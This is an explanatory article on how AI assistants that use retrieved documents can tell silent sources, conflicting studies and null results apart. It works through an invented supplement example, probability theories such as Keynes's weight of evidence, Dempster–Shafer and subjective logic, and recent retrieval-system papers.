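# Telling absent evidence apart from contradicting evidence in AI advice

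## What it means for sources to be silent, to disagree, or to be bypassed

Before answering a factual question, AI assistants often search for web pages, journal abstracts or an organisation's own files, and a language model writes the answer with the results in view. Sometimes that material settles the question, sometimes none of it is relevant, and sometimes the studies in it contradict one another. Someone making a decision needs to know which of these has happened, and a phrase like "the evidence is unclear" does not make that clear. The model can also answer from what it learned in training, without using the documents.

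An invented example, which will recur, makes the cases concrete. A person asks an assistant whether supplement X relieves night cramps. The assistant holds one of four packets:

- Packet A: five pages about X (its price, its manufacture, its effect on sleep) that never address cramps.
- Packet B: five trials of X for night cramps, of which three found relief and two found none.
- Packet C: one large, precise trial that looked for relief and found none.
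- Packet D: the same pages as packet A, but the model remembers relevant facts about X and cramps from its training.

| Packet | Right kind of answer | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A: silent pages | "None of the pages I found deals with cramps, so they don't point either way. I can look for trials." | "No, X does not help with cramps." |
| B: split trials | "The trials disagree: three found relief and two did not. They may have used different doses or different patients, so that is worth comparing." | "Nobody knows whether X works." |
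| C: precise trial, no relief | "Probably not. A large trial looked for relief and found none big enough to matter." | "There is no research on this." |
| D: silent pages, informed model | "The pages I found don't deal with cramps. What I can tell you comes from general knowledge, which I haven't checked against a source." | The remembered facts, with the five pages cited as support. |

Some wrong answers sound modest. "Nobody knows" sounds like careful advice, but it is misleading for packet B, because five research teams have run trials and reported their results.

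### Evidence states

The evidence state of a set of sources is whether they settle a question, are silent on it, or conflict over it. Silent sources neither support nor oppose any answer. Sources conflict when some support an answer and others oppose it, about the same question and under the same conditions. Suppose the three favourable trials in packet B gave 400 milligrams of X a day and the other two gave 50. The trials may then not contradict each other, because the supplement may work at one dose and fail at the other. An apparent conflict is a disagreement that disappears once someone states the differences in date, population, dose or meaning.

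*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts sets of two to four research abstracts by how they relate to a question. One question asked how oxidised LDL, a form of cholesterol, affects a protein called cytochrome c. One study found that more of the protein was released in muscle cells from the human aorta, while another found that its movement was reduced in a line of immune cells. These findings no longer conflict once the cell type is specified. Another question asked how the heart hormone ANP affects the kidney enzyme renin. Some rat studies report stimulation and others report inhibition, and no such detail resolves the conflict.

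Silence can be harder to spot than conflict, because a source that doesn't answer the question may still contain every keyword in it. Zhang and colleagues asked how sodium affects the hormone prolactin and supplied abstracts about how prolactin affects sodium. Both terms appear throughout the abstracts, but the abstracts don't answer the question.

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, use a simpler rule based on how many answers the documents support. The system should give the answer if there is only one, decline if there are none, and report a conflict if there are several. The rule has no separate category for apparent conflict, but the authors have a sound reason for wanting three outcomes instead of the usual two (answer or refuse). A model that answers confidently from contradictory documents ignores evidence against its answer, which isn't the case when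 the documents don't address the question.

An evidence state depends on both the question and the sources, so the same documents can be in different states for different questions. *Magnesium for muscle cramps*, a 2020 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, is a real counterpart to supplement X. It covers 11 trials. Five, mostly in older adults with night cramps, pointed to little or no benefit. Five more enrolled pregnant women, and their results conflicted. Of the three that compared magnesium with a placebo, one found that it reduced both the frequency and intensity of cramps, one found that it reduced neither, and one reported frequencies that the reviewers could not reconcile. The reviewers found no trials in people who cramp while exercising. An older adult, a pregnant woman and a runner who ask "does magnesium help with cramps?" should therefore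 get three different kinds of answer from this one review.

### Null results

A null result comes from a study that looked for an effect and did not find one. Unlike silence, it is evidence, and Zhang and colleagues told their annotation system to treat it that way. Its strength as evidence depends on the study's precision, which is why packet C specifies a large, precise trial.

The usual statistical test assumes that there is no effect and checks whether the data would be surprising if that were true. Unsurprising data may mean that the effect is absent or that the study was too small to detect it, and the test alone cannot distinguish the two. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the reported calculation called for 1,800. The investigators concluded that the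 treatments worked equally well, but their margin of error allowed for a difference of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

To show that an effect is absent, or at least too small to matter, researchers must first set the smallest effect that would matter. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains how they can then use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data reject an effect at least that large in each direction. If the data reject both, any remaining effect is too small to matter. If they reject only one, the study is inconclusive, even if an ordinary test found no significant effect.

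In trials of magnesium for cramps, for example, older adults taking magnesium had on average 0.18 fewer cramps a week than those on placebo. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.84 fewer to 0.49 more. Someone who would take the tablets only if they prevented at least one cramp a week on average can treat that as a "probably not", but someone who would be glad of half a cramp fewer cannot, because the interval includes that reduction.

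The same point applies to packet B. If the two trials that found no relief were small, they are only weak evidence against the other three, so counting them as three against two overstates the disagreement.

### How a model can bypass its documents

A model's prior knowledge is what it learned in training and can state without any document. Research papers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a second source, documents that a system fetches and gives to the model before it answers.

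Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever turned the question and each passage into lists of numbers, scored how well each passage's list matched the question's, and passed the few best passages to a language model. The model then wrote an answer from the question and those passages. Today's assistants may search the live web and repeat the search several times, but the basic sequence is the same.

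Two features of this design matter for supplement X. First, a retriever that returns the five best matches will return five pages even if nothing in its collection deals with cramps, which is how a packet A comes about. Second, the retrieved documents are only added to the model's input, so the model still draws on everything it learned in training. In one question set, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. They presented this as an advantage, and for trivia questions it is. But a person who reads the answer as a report of the sources has no way to notice that it came from the model's training instead.

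Whether a model relies on its memory or on the text it is given can change with the wording of the question. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 openly available models false statements, such as a wrong capital for a country, and then asked for the fact. Rewording the question alone could shift a model's reliance on memory by tens of percentage points. Planted falsehoods are a harsh test, however. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models reject their documents less often when the documents come from real searches, and that when and why models reject them is still poorly understood.

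A model's memory can also affect its answers without fully replacing the documents. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) swapped the real names, dates and figures in encyclopedia passages for fictitious ones. All nine models they tested reasoned less accurately about the altered passages, but they rarely gave the real-world answer.

Models can also fail in the opposite way. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues that gave six models of that period questions they could already answer, each with a passage. Across the six, the models dropped their trained answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant. Given packet D, a model like these might answer that it has no information about X and cramps, even though it learned about them in training.

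Packet D contains no conflict in the sense defined above. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) separates disagreement among retrieved documents from disagreement between the documents and the model's memory. Neither occurs in packet D, since the pages make no claim about cramps for memory to contradict. The evidence state is silence, as in packet A. The two cases differ only in what the model knows, and whether it should use that knowledge is a separate question.

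An assistant can also abstain, which means declining to answer, with or without giving a reason. Saying only "I can't say" is defensible for packet A but wrong for packet C, and the person who hears it can't tell which packet led to it. Calibration is how closely an assistant's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a well-calibrated assistant says it is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be correct.

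### What each confusion costs

Suppose the person with cramps also takes a blood thinner and asks whether X is safe with it. None of the five pages in packet A mentions blood thinners. If the assistant then says "X has no known interactions", it is giving an assurance of safety that no one has checked. Altman warned in 1995 against reading safety into missing evidence, and one of his examples was the possible spread of BSE (mad cow disease) from cattle to people. In March 1996 the British government announced that this had probably happened.

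Reading silence as "no" can also deprive people of something useful. In *EBM's Six Dangerous Words* (2020), an essay that the medical journal JAMA reprinted that year, the physician R. Scott Braithwaite criticizes the phrase "there is no evidence to suggest". He points out that it is technically correct to say there is no evidence to suggest that looking both ways before crossing a street saves lives, since nobody has run the trial. The phrase may mean that studies have shown no benefit or that nobody has done the studies. A doctor or insurer who assumes the first meaning may withhold a treatment that works. In *The language of evidence*, Salisbury (2021) gives an example from medical writing, a conclusion that "no evidence" supported bright light therapy for sleep problems in people over 60, when no one had done a trial.

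The 2020 magnesium review has been misreported in the same way. Examine's *does low magnesium lead to muscle cramps*, a page on a supplements website, says the review found magnesium unlikely to reduce exercise-induced cramps, but the review included no trials of exercise-induced cramps. An assistant that retrieved the page and not the review would repeat the error and cite the page as its source.

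Reporting a lack of evidence as disagreement does a different kind of harm. If an AI says that experts disagree about an untested supplement, the person will reasonably assume that some study found relief, which makes the supplement seem better supported than it is. They may also look for two camps that do not exist, and later treat a doctor's statement that "no one has tested it" as one side's opinion.

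When an assistant reports conflicting evidence as "unknown", the user doesn't hear about studies that could have helped. In *can taking magnesium prevent muscle cramps*, from the American consumer group CSPI, the magnesium review's lead author says his team "couldn't draw any conclusions" about pregnancy, certain neurological disorders or exercise. That is a fair summary of what the review could conclude, but it groups pregnant women, who have five flawed and inconsistent trials to discuss with a doctor, with runners, who have none.

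Altman recounts the history of drugs, mostly streptokinase, that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five of 24 trials had shown a statistically significant effect, but pooling all the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors were slow to see the drug's value because most of the individual trials looked unimpressive. Much of the disagreement between trials was only apparent and came from trials too small to detect a real benefit. An adviser who saw the mixed results and reported "unknown" would have hidden an effective treatment.

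Mishandling packets C and D can also harm the person asking. Someone told that "there is no research" on X may keep buying a product that a good trial has already found ineffective, and put up with its side effects. If the assistant attributes remembered facts to pages that lack them, the person can't use the citation to check those facts, which may be years out of date.

### Why the next step differs

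The evidence state also determines what the assistant should do before it answers. With packet A, it should search further, under other names for X or in clinical trial registers. With packet B, it already has studies on the point, and five more pages of general information about X would add little. It should instead compare the trials by size, how well they were run, dose, participants and length of treatment. Medicine has formal rules for grading studies in this way.

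Some retrieval systems already distinguish absent evidence from contradicting evidence. The system in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) checks whether its first batch of documents is sufficient and, if not, records why. It records an "informational gap" when the documents barely support part of the question, and then concentrates its next query on that part. It records a "conflict indicator" when the supporting documents are inconsistent, and then searches for material that would clarify the inconsistency. A system that recorded only "insufficient" would have no basis for choosing between the two queries.

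For packet C, the remaining check is whether the trial covers the person asking, because a precise result in older adults is weak evidence about pregnancy. For packet D, the model can use the remembered facts as search terms. If it recalls a trial of X in people with night cramps, it can look for that trial by name, and finding it would give the person evidence they can read instead of an unsourced recollection.

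## Why a single probability cannot show the difference

The person with cramps might ask how likely supplement X is to work. With packet A, an assistant could reasonably answer 50%, because nothing in the pages favours either side. With packet B, it could also answer about 50% if the favourable and unfavourable trials roughly cancel out. And if large trials had shown that X relieves half the people who take it, 50% would be the right answer for any one of them. Someone who hears only "50%" can't tell whether the evidence is missing, conflicting or strong.

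### Balance and weight

In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) separated two properties of a body of evidence. Its balance is how much stronger the favourable evidence is than the unfavourable, and this determines the probability. Its weight is the total amount of relevant evidence. A new finding may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

In Keynes's example, one urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half for both, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the first urn. Keynes also held that irrelevant information adds no weight, and that evidence on both sides is relevant even if it leaves the probability unchanged. By that standard, the five pages in packet A add no weight, while the five trials in packet B add a good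 deal. Lawyers, however, typically use "weight of evidence" to mean the balance of evidence for and against a claim, as Peden (2018) points out.

Keynes was unsure how much his distinction mattered in practice. He found it hard to think of a clear case in which weight should change a decision, and he saw no principle for deciding when to stop gathering evidence. But he returned to the idea in *The General Theory*, his 1936 book on economics, where he warned against relying heavily on "very uncertain" matters. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) notes that he explained in a footnote that he did not mean "very improbable", and referred readers to the earlier chapter.

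The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a well-known betting problem that suggests many people care about weight. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the reverse, so no single set of probabilities fits both. A preference for known odds explains both choices, although some economists think people instead suspect that the person offering the bet has an advantage.

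One remedy is to replace the single probability with a range. For a coin known to be fair, the probability of heads is exactly 0.5. For a coin we know nothing about, it is the whole range from 0 to 1. This separates solid evidence from missing evidence, but it identifies conflicting evidence less reliably. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range is wide even though there is evidence on both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore cautions against using the width of the range to measure how much evidence there is.

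### What counts can and cannot show

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It is a curve over rates from 0 to 1, and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate is equally plausible. Each success then adds one to a, and each failure adds one to b.

Let the rate be the share of people with cramps whom X relieves. Before any data, its distribution is Beta(1, 1). After 50 people find relief and 50 do not, it is Beta(51, 51). Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.29 for the first and 0.05 for the second. If the next person finds relief, the first mean rises to 0.667 and the second to 0.505. Defenders of single probabilities reply to their critics that the weight of the evidence shows up in how far the next observation would move the estimate.

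The example works because the counts describe a rate. Beta(51, 51) represents strong, consistent evidence that X helps about half of the people who take it. Whether X works at all is a yes-or-no question, with no rate to estimate. Suppose each trial is independent and gives the right verdict 80% of the time. A favourable trial then multiplies the odds that X works by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and an unfavourable one divides them by 4. Starting from even odds, fifty trials on each side cancel exactly and leave the probability at 0.5, the same as with no trials. One more favourable trial raises it to 0.8 in either case, so the response to new evidence doesn't show the difference either.

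The two cases differ only if the reliability of the trials is uncertain. Suppose every trial used the same questionnaire, which is equally likely to be good (each trial is right 80% of the time) or useless (each is right 50% of the time). An even split is then evidence that the questionnaire is useless, so the next trial counts for less than it would if there had been no earlier trials.

| Trials so far | Probability after one more favourable trial, reliability known to be 80% | The same, reliability uncertain |
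|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 5 for, 5 against | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 50 for, 50 against | 0.80 | 0.50 |

How much a sixth trial should add to packet B therefore depends on why the first five disagree, which a single probability does not show.

### Belief that stays uncommitted

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, allows part of a belief to remain uncommitted. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) introduces it with a light bulb that is either on or off. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 could mean that the two states really are equally likely or that nobody knows whether the bulb is on. In Dempster–Shafer theory, each source can divide one unit of belief, called mass, among "on", "off", and the set of both. Mass on the set represents ignorance.

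Suppose that one source puts 0.8 on "X works" and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, while another puts 0.8 on "X does not work" and also leaves 0.2. To combine them, multiply each part of the first by each part of the second:

- "Works" with "does not work": 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. These are incompatible, so this is the conflict mass.
- "Works" with uncommitted: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which supports "works".
- Uncommitted with "does not work": 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which supports "does not work".
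- Uncommitted with uncommitted: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which stays uncommitted.

Dempster's rule then discards the 0.64 and divides the remaining masses by 0.36 so that they total 1 again, a step called normalising. A later rule by Ronald Yager adds the conflicting mass to the uncommitted mass instead.

| Sources and treatment | Works | Does not work | Uncommitted | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent sources | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
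| Opposed sources, conflict kept | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Opposed sources, normalised (Dempster) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | not shown |
| Opposed sources, conflict moved (Yager) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.68 | not shown |

A silent source leaves all its mass uncommitted, so combining it with another source changes nothing. All three treatments of the opposed sources give results that differ from silence, but only the second row shows the disagreement explicitly. After normalising, support for "works" lies between 0.444 and 0.556, depending on where the uncommitted mass belongs, and that narrow range looks like good evidence for a figure near one half. Yager's rule makes the same disagreement look more like a shortage of evidence.

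In 1979, Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, objected to the normalising step in Dempster's rule. In his best-known example, two doctors examine a patient. One puts 0.99 on meningitis and 0.01 on a brain tumour, and the other puts 0.99 on concussion and 0.01 on a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their values for it gives 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and scales the 0.0001 up to 1, so it makes a tumour certain although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

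Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor gave zero to the other's main diagnosis, which rules it out completely, and if both are right to do so, only the tumour remains. If each doctor instead leaves 10% of the mass uncommitted to allow for error, the same rule gives about 0.47 each to meningitis and concussion and 0.01 to the tumour. This reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to choose a sensible allowance for every source.

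Others changed Dempster's rule. Yager's version dates from 1987, and Philippe Smets's "transferable belief model" of 1990 can record the conflict separately instead of redistributing it, as in the second row of the table. Dempster's rule also assumes that the sources are distinct, so two pages that each give 0.8 support to "works" combine to 0.96 even if both copied the same press release. Thierry Denœux's "cautious rule" avoids this problem because combining a piece of evidence with itself leaves it unchanged.

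Recent AI systems differ in how they represent conflicting evidence. *InfoGatherer* (2026) describes a program that asks patients or legal clients follow-up questions until it can choose an answer. According to its appendix, conflict should be tracked explicitly and not silently counted as ignorance, yet the program combines evidence with Yager's rule, which counts conflict as ignorance. The program first asks questions that would reduce ignorance, so it may treat a contradiction between two textbooks as a missing fact about the patient.

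*ERA* (2026) has a separate score for conflict between a model's memory and its retrieved documents. But it sorts the evidence into "supported" and "unsupported", and documents that lack the information count towards "unsupported". Packet D could therefore register as a conflict, although its pages just do not address the question.

### Four values and a triple

A simpler approach drops the numbers. In the 1970s the philosopher Nuel Belnap, building on work by J. Michael Dunn, proposed a logic for computers that take in information from several informants. For each statement the computer records separately whether anything supports it and whether anything opposes it. The two records give four values:

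| Value | Support? | Opposition? | "X relieves night cramps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | no | Only favourable trials |
| False | no | yes | Packet C |
| Both | yes | yes | Packet B |
| Neither | no | no | Packets A and D |

In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so one clash would make the whole database useless. Belnap's rules prevent this, so the computer can still reason about everything else. But his four values don't record how strong the evidence is. One careless trial turns "false" into "both", however large the trial in packet C was, and no later evidence can turn it back. A system that uses only these values also needs a precise statement from the start, because conflicting results from trials at different doses would count as "both" until someone split the statement by dose.

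Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, adds strength. It describes an opinion by three numbers that sum to 1 (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) together with a base rate, the probability to assume before any specific evidence. With r observations in favour and s against, the usual formulas for a yes/no question are:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

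With no observations, the triple of belief, disbelief and uncertainty is (0, 0, 1). With 50 observations for and 50 against, it is about (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). The single probability is the belief plus the uncertainty times the base rate, so at a base rate of 0.5 both triples give 0.5. If only one in ten supplements of this kind worked, the probability with no observations would drop to 0.1, while the probability with 100 observations would stay near 0.5.

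The triple contains the same information as the Beta distribution, so it has the same limit. Its three numbers are the same whether fifty people found relief and fifty did not, or fifty studies fall on each side of a dispute. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026), which compares several of these systems, describes a reasoning program called GK that reports conflict as a separate quantity.

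### EvidentialRAG: conflict turned into uncertainty

Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026), in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, apply this mathematics to retrieved documents. The system works in five steps:

1. It retrieves five passages for a question.
2. A small language model reads each passage, extracts any answer in it, and scores how strongly the passage supports each candidate answer. It merges different wordings of the same answer, so that "NYC" and "New York City" don't count as a disagreement.
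3. A formula like the one in subjective logic turns the scores into masses. An irrelevant passage leaves nearly all its mass uncommitted.
4. The system combines the passages one after another. At each step it moves 60% of the conflict into the uncommitted mass and shares the rest among the answers in proportion to their support.
5. The final uncommitted mass is the uncertainty score, which determines the response. Below 0.35 a larger model answers directly, from 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains that the sources disagree, and from 0.65 upwards it declines to give a definite answer.

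For the two opposed sources in the worked case, the score is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64, or about 0.42, so the system correctly reports a disagreement. When all the sources are silent, the score is 1, and the system correctly abstains. Scores in between are ambiguous. If one passage puts 0.5 on "X works" and the other four are silent, the score is 0.5. In that band, the model is instructed to say that the sources disagree, although no source opposes the claim.

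The order of the passages also matters, because the system moves part of the conflict at every step. An example is packet B, with each trial assigning 0.8 to its own result. The published formula gives a score of 0.34 and a direct answer of "no" if the three favourable trials come first, but a score of 0.12 and a direct answer of "yes" if the two unfavourable trials come first. Combining all five trials before moving any conflict, as *InfoGatherer* does with text snippets, would give a score of 0.57 at the same 60% setting, and the system would report the disagreement.

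Conflict therefore can no longer be read from the score used to choose the response. The system calculates the average conflict between pairs of passages but uses it only as a diagnostic. The answering model also receives a summary of the evidence, so it may still detect the conflict. A system that also used the average conflict to choose a response could distinguish one weak source from two that contradict each other.

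Even so, EvidentialRAG did better than its competitors in tests with two Llama 3 models from 2024. On questions with ambiguous or contradictory web pages, its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.122, compared with 0.154 for Corrective RAG, the best competing system, and 0.245 for plain retrieval. It explained the disagreement in 51.2% of the conflicting cases, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. This share depended heavily on how the system handled conflict. It was 31.2% with Dempster's normalisation and 49.8% when the system moved all the conflict into uncertainty, which was about as good as moving 60%.

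EvidentialRAG's refusals were correct 72.5% of the time, and it refused in 68.3% of the cases where it should have. Corrective RAG's figures were 55.3% and 48.2%. (The paper gives EvidentialRAG a combined score of 71.5, but its two figures yield 70.3.) These numbers can't show whether a system distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence. Hossain and colleagues count both an abstention and a report of disagreement as a refusal, and they count a refusal as correct if the documents either lack an answer or conflict over it. A system that said "the sources disagree" about packet A would therefore be marked correct.

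### AutoDiscovery: an option not to comment

The uncertainty can also be in the model's beliefs. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a system that generates hypotheses about a dataset, tests them by writing and running code, and looks for results that shift a language model's stated belief. To measure that belief, the system repeatedly prompts the model to judge whether a hypothesis is true. If k of 30 GPT-4o responses are "true", it records the belief as a Beta(1 + k, 31 − k) distribution. After the experiment, it prompts the model again and adds the new counts to the old ones.

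Adding the counts explicitly changed the result. GPT-4o first put the probability that health is a strong predictor of lifespan at 0.96. When the researchers showed it 25 facts for the claim and 25 against, its answers fell to 0.51, about what they would be with no initial leaning either way. Combining the two sets of answers with the Beta formula gave 0.74.

However, the original method could not represent ignorance. With 30 forced answers, the two numbers in the Beta distribution always add up to 32. A model with strong evidence on both sides might answer "true" 15 times, and so might a model with no evidence. Both would produce Beta(16, 16), a fairly narrow curve around one half. The counts measure how often the model gives each answer, so asking it more times narrows the curve without adding evidence about the world.

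An update in February 2026 replaced "true" and "false" with five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true" with "uncertain" in the middle, and added a sixth, "cannot comment". Agarwal and colleagues intend "uncertain" for balanced evidence and "cannot comment" for a lack of relevant evidence. Each "uncertain" answer counts as half a success and half a failure, so thirty of them again give Beta(16, 16). If the model answers "cannot comment" 27 times and "uncertain" three times, only the three "uncertain" answers count, which gives the much wider Beta(2.5, 2.5). Balanced evidence and a lack of evidence now produce different results, provided that the model picks the right option, but the update reports no test of whether it does.

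## When silence is itself evidence

The five pages in packet A aren't evidence for or against supplement X, because nobody would expect a page about its price or manufacture to discuss cramps. Silence is evidence when we would expect the source to mention the subject. If the person who takes a blood thinner finds a thorough, up-to-date list of X's interactions and blood thinners aren't on it, that is a reason to think X doesn't interact with them. The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" applies to the five pages but not to the list.

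Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the saying to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard attributed it to another geologist, Dugald Bell. A critic had found no ridge of debris to mark the edge of a glacier, so he argued that some out-of-place boulders in England had been anchors for Danish pirates. Sheppard replied that a missing ridge would not prove that there had been no ice. Two years later, Bell himself argued from missing evidence. He rejected a theory that the sea had once covered the land, because a sea that high would have left traces all over the country and geologists had found very few. The two arguments are compatible if a sea would almost certainly leave traces but a glacier might not leave a ridge.

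### How far silence should lower a probability

Let H be the claim that X interacts with blood thinners, and suppose its probability is 0.3 before anyone checks. Let m be the chance that a source would mention the interaction if it were real, and f the chance that it would report one by mistake if there were none. The chance of silence is then 1 − m if H is true and 1 − f if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

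odds of H after silence = odds of H before × (1 − m) / (1 − f)

Silence therefore lowers the probability whenever m is larger than f. If the source never reports a false interaction, f is 0 and silence cuts the odds by the fraction m. The starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the source would mention a real interaction 90% of the time, silence cuts the odds to 0.043, a probability of about 0.04. If it would mention one only 10% of the time, silence lowers the probability only from 0.3 to about 0.28.

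| Chance that the source would mention a real interaction | Probability of an interaction after silence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.28 |
| 0% | 0.30 |

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an online essay, explains that the starting probability is a weighted average of the probability after a mention and the probability after silence, so if a mention would raise the probability, silence must lower it. In the 10% row, a mention would be conclusive but would come only 3% of the time, so silence, which comes the other 97% of the time, lowers the probability only slightly. As with silence in the 90% row, the null result in packet C is evidence because a large, precise trial would probably have detected a real benefit.

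Brewer credits the philosopher Elliott Sober with this analysis, which he set out in 2009. On Sober's account the saying is strictly false, but it does little harm where the evidence was unlikely to turn up anyway. Brewer thinks this undervalues weak silences. Some geologists take the lack of certain rocks from before about a billion years ago as a sign that the Earth's plates were not moving then, although rocks that old often don't survive. Treating the gap as meaningful has led them to ask whether the rocks would have survived, which can be investigated. The prospect of raising such questions is a good reason to look into a silence, but it doesn't make the silence stronger evidence in the meantime.

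When a source often claims benefits that aren't real, its silence can be stronger evidence than its claims. Suppose the probability that X relieves cramps is also 0.3, and that the seller's page would advertise relief 90% of the time if X worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. Advertising relief raises the probability only to 0.39, while a page that lists other benefits but leaves out cramps lowers it to 0.10. Hahn and co-authors used a similar idea to explain how someone can be "damned by faint praise". If a reference praises only an employee's punctuality, the reader wonders why it leaves out everything else. The pages in packet A are neutral only if none of them is a sales page of this kind.

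Several weak silences can also add up. Suppose an interaction has a 0.30 probability of being real, and five independent sources would each mention it 10% of the time if it were. If none of them mentions it, the probability falls to 0.20. If all five copied the same leaflet, they count as one source, and the probability falls only to 0.28.

### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, with the standard example that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, reply that such arguments are weak, not unsound. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare the ghost argument with "this drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects". The drug argument can be good if researchers have run tests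 that would have revealed side effects. The ghost argument is poor because we have no test that would detect a ghost, and ghosts were improbable to begin with.

In the paper's example of a staff picnic, the organiser reports that Smith "hasn't said that he's not coming". This is no evidence either way if nobody has replied yet, but it means Smith is coming if everyone has. Between these extremes, confidence that he is coming should grow with the share of people who have replied, which corresponds to m in the formula.

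Hahn and colleagues then tested whether people reason this way. They gave 72 students short arguments based on a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive or a train timetable, and asked them to rate how convincing each was from 0 to 10. The students always found a direct statement more convincing than an omission, but they did not dismiss omissions, and their ratings depended on the source. They gave 6.2 to the argument that a book was on the shelf, since the catalogue did not list it as missing, but only 4.0 to the argument that a book was not on the shelf, since the catalogue did not list it as there.

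### Closed worlds, open worlds and coverage

Database designers must decide in advance what an omission means. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes two policies. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats a simple factual statement as false if it cannot prove the statement from the database. Under the open-world assumption, the program gives only answers it can prove and treats everything else as unknown.

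A train timetable is a closed world. If it doesn't list Hatfield among the stops of the 13:00 from London to Newcastle, the train doesn't stop there. A folder of web pages about X is an open world. The closed-world assumption sets m to 1 in the formula, so silence brings the probability to zero. The open-world assumption leaves m unspecified, so we can't conclude anything from silence.

Many collections are closed on some matters and open on others. A drug interaction database might list every interaction with prescription drugs but only a few with foods. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey, describes formal statements that tell a program which parts of a collection are complete. It also explains why an open collection needs explicit negatives. Without an entry such as "X does not interact with warfarin", a program can't tell whether an empty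 field means that there is no interaction or that nobody has recorded one.

A source's coverage is the range of cases it would have listed if they existed. *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) builds on the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's conditions for trusting an absence. The source must reliably report on the subject, it must have had enough time to do so, it must have reported nothing, and the person relying on it must be in a position to notice a report. For the blood thinner, an interaction list last updated in 2023 fails the time condition if the key case reports came out in 2025. An assistant that reads only the first half of the list fails the noticing condition.

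### CROWN-QA: does the model check coverage?

Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, tested whether language models take the evidence's coverage into account. In every question in their test, CROWN-QA, the supposed fact appears nowhere in the evidence, and the model must choose between "no" (labelled "certified negative") and "unknown". "No" is right only if the evidence is complete for some range of cases and that range contains everything the question asks about.

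One item concerns the label of the drug atropine. The question is whether Section 5, "Warnings and Precautions", contains the exact phrase "Impaired Renal Function", which refers to poorly working kidneys. The phrase is missing from all three versions of the evidence:

| Evidence shown | Right answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| All of Section 5, up to the heading of Section 6 | No | It covers everything the question asks about |
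| All of subsection 5.2, on raised blood pressure | Unknown | It is complete, but only for one part of the section |
| The label's "Highlights" page | Unknown | The page itself warns that it leaves information out |

A "no" here means only that the phrase is missing from that section. The section could discuss kidney disease in other words, so the "no" does not mean that atropine is safe for people who have it. An assistant that told them it was safe would be concluding "no" about something its coverage doesn't settle, an error called over-closure. The opposite error, answering "unknown" when the coverage is complete, is called under-closure.

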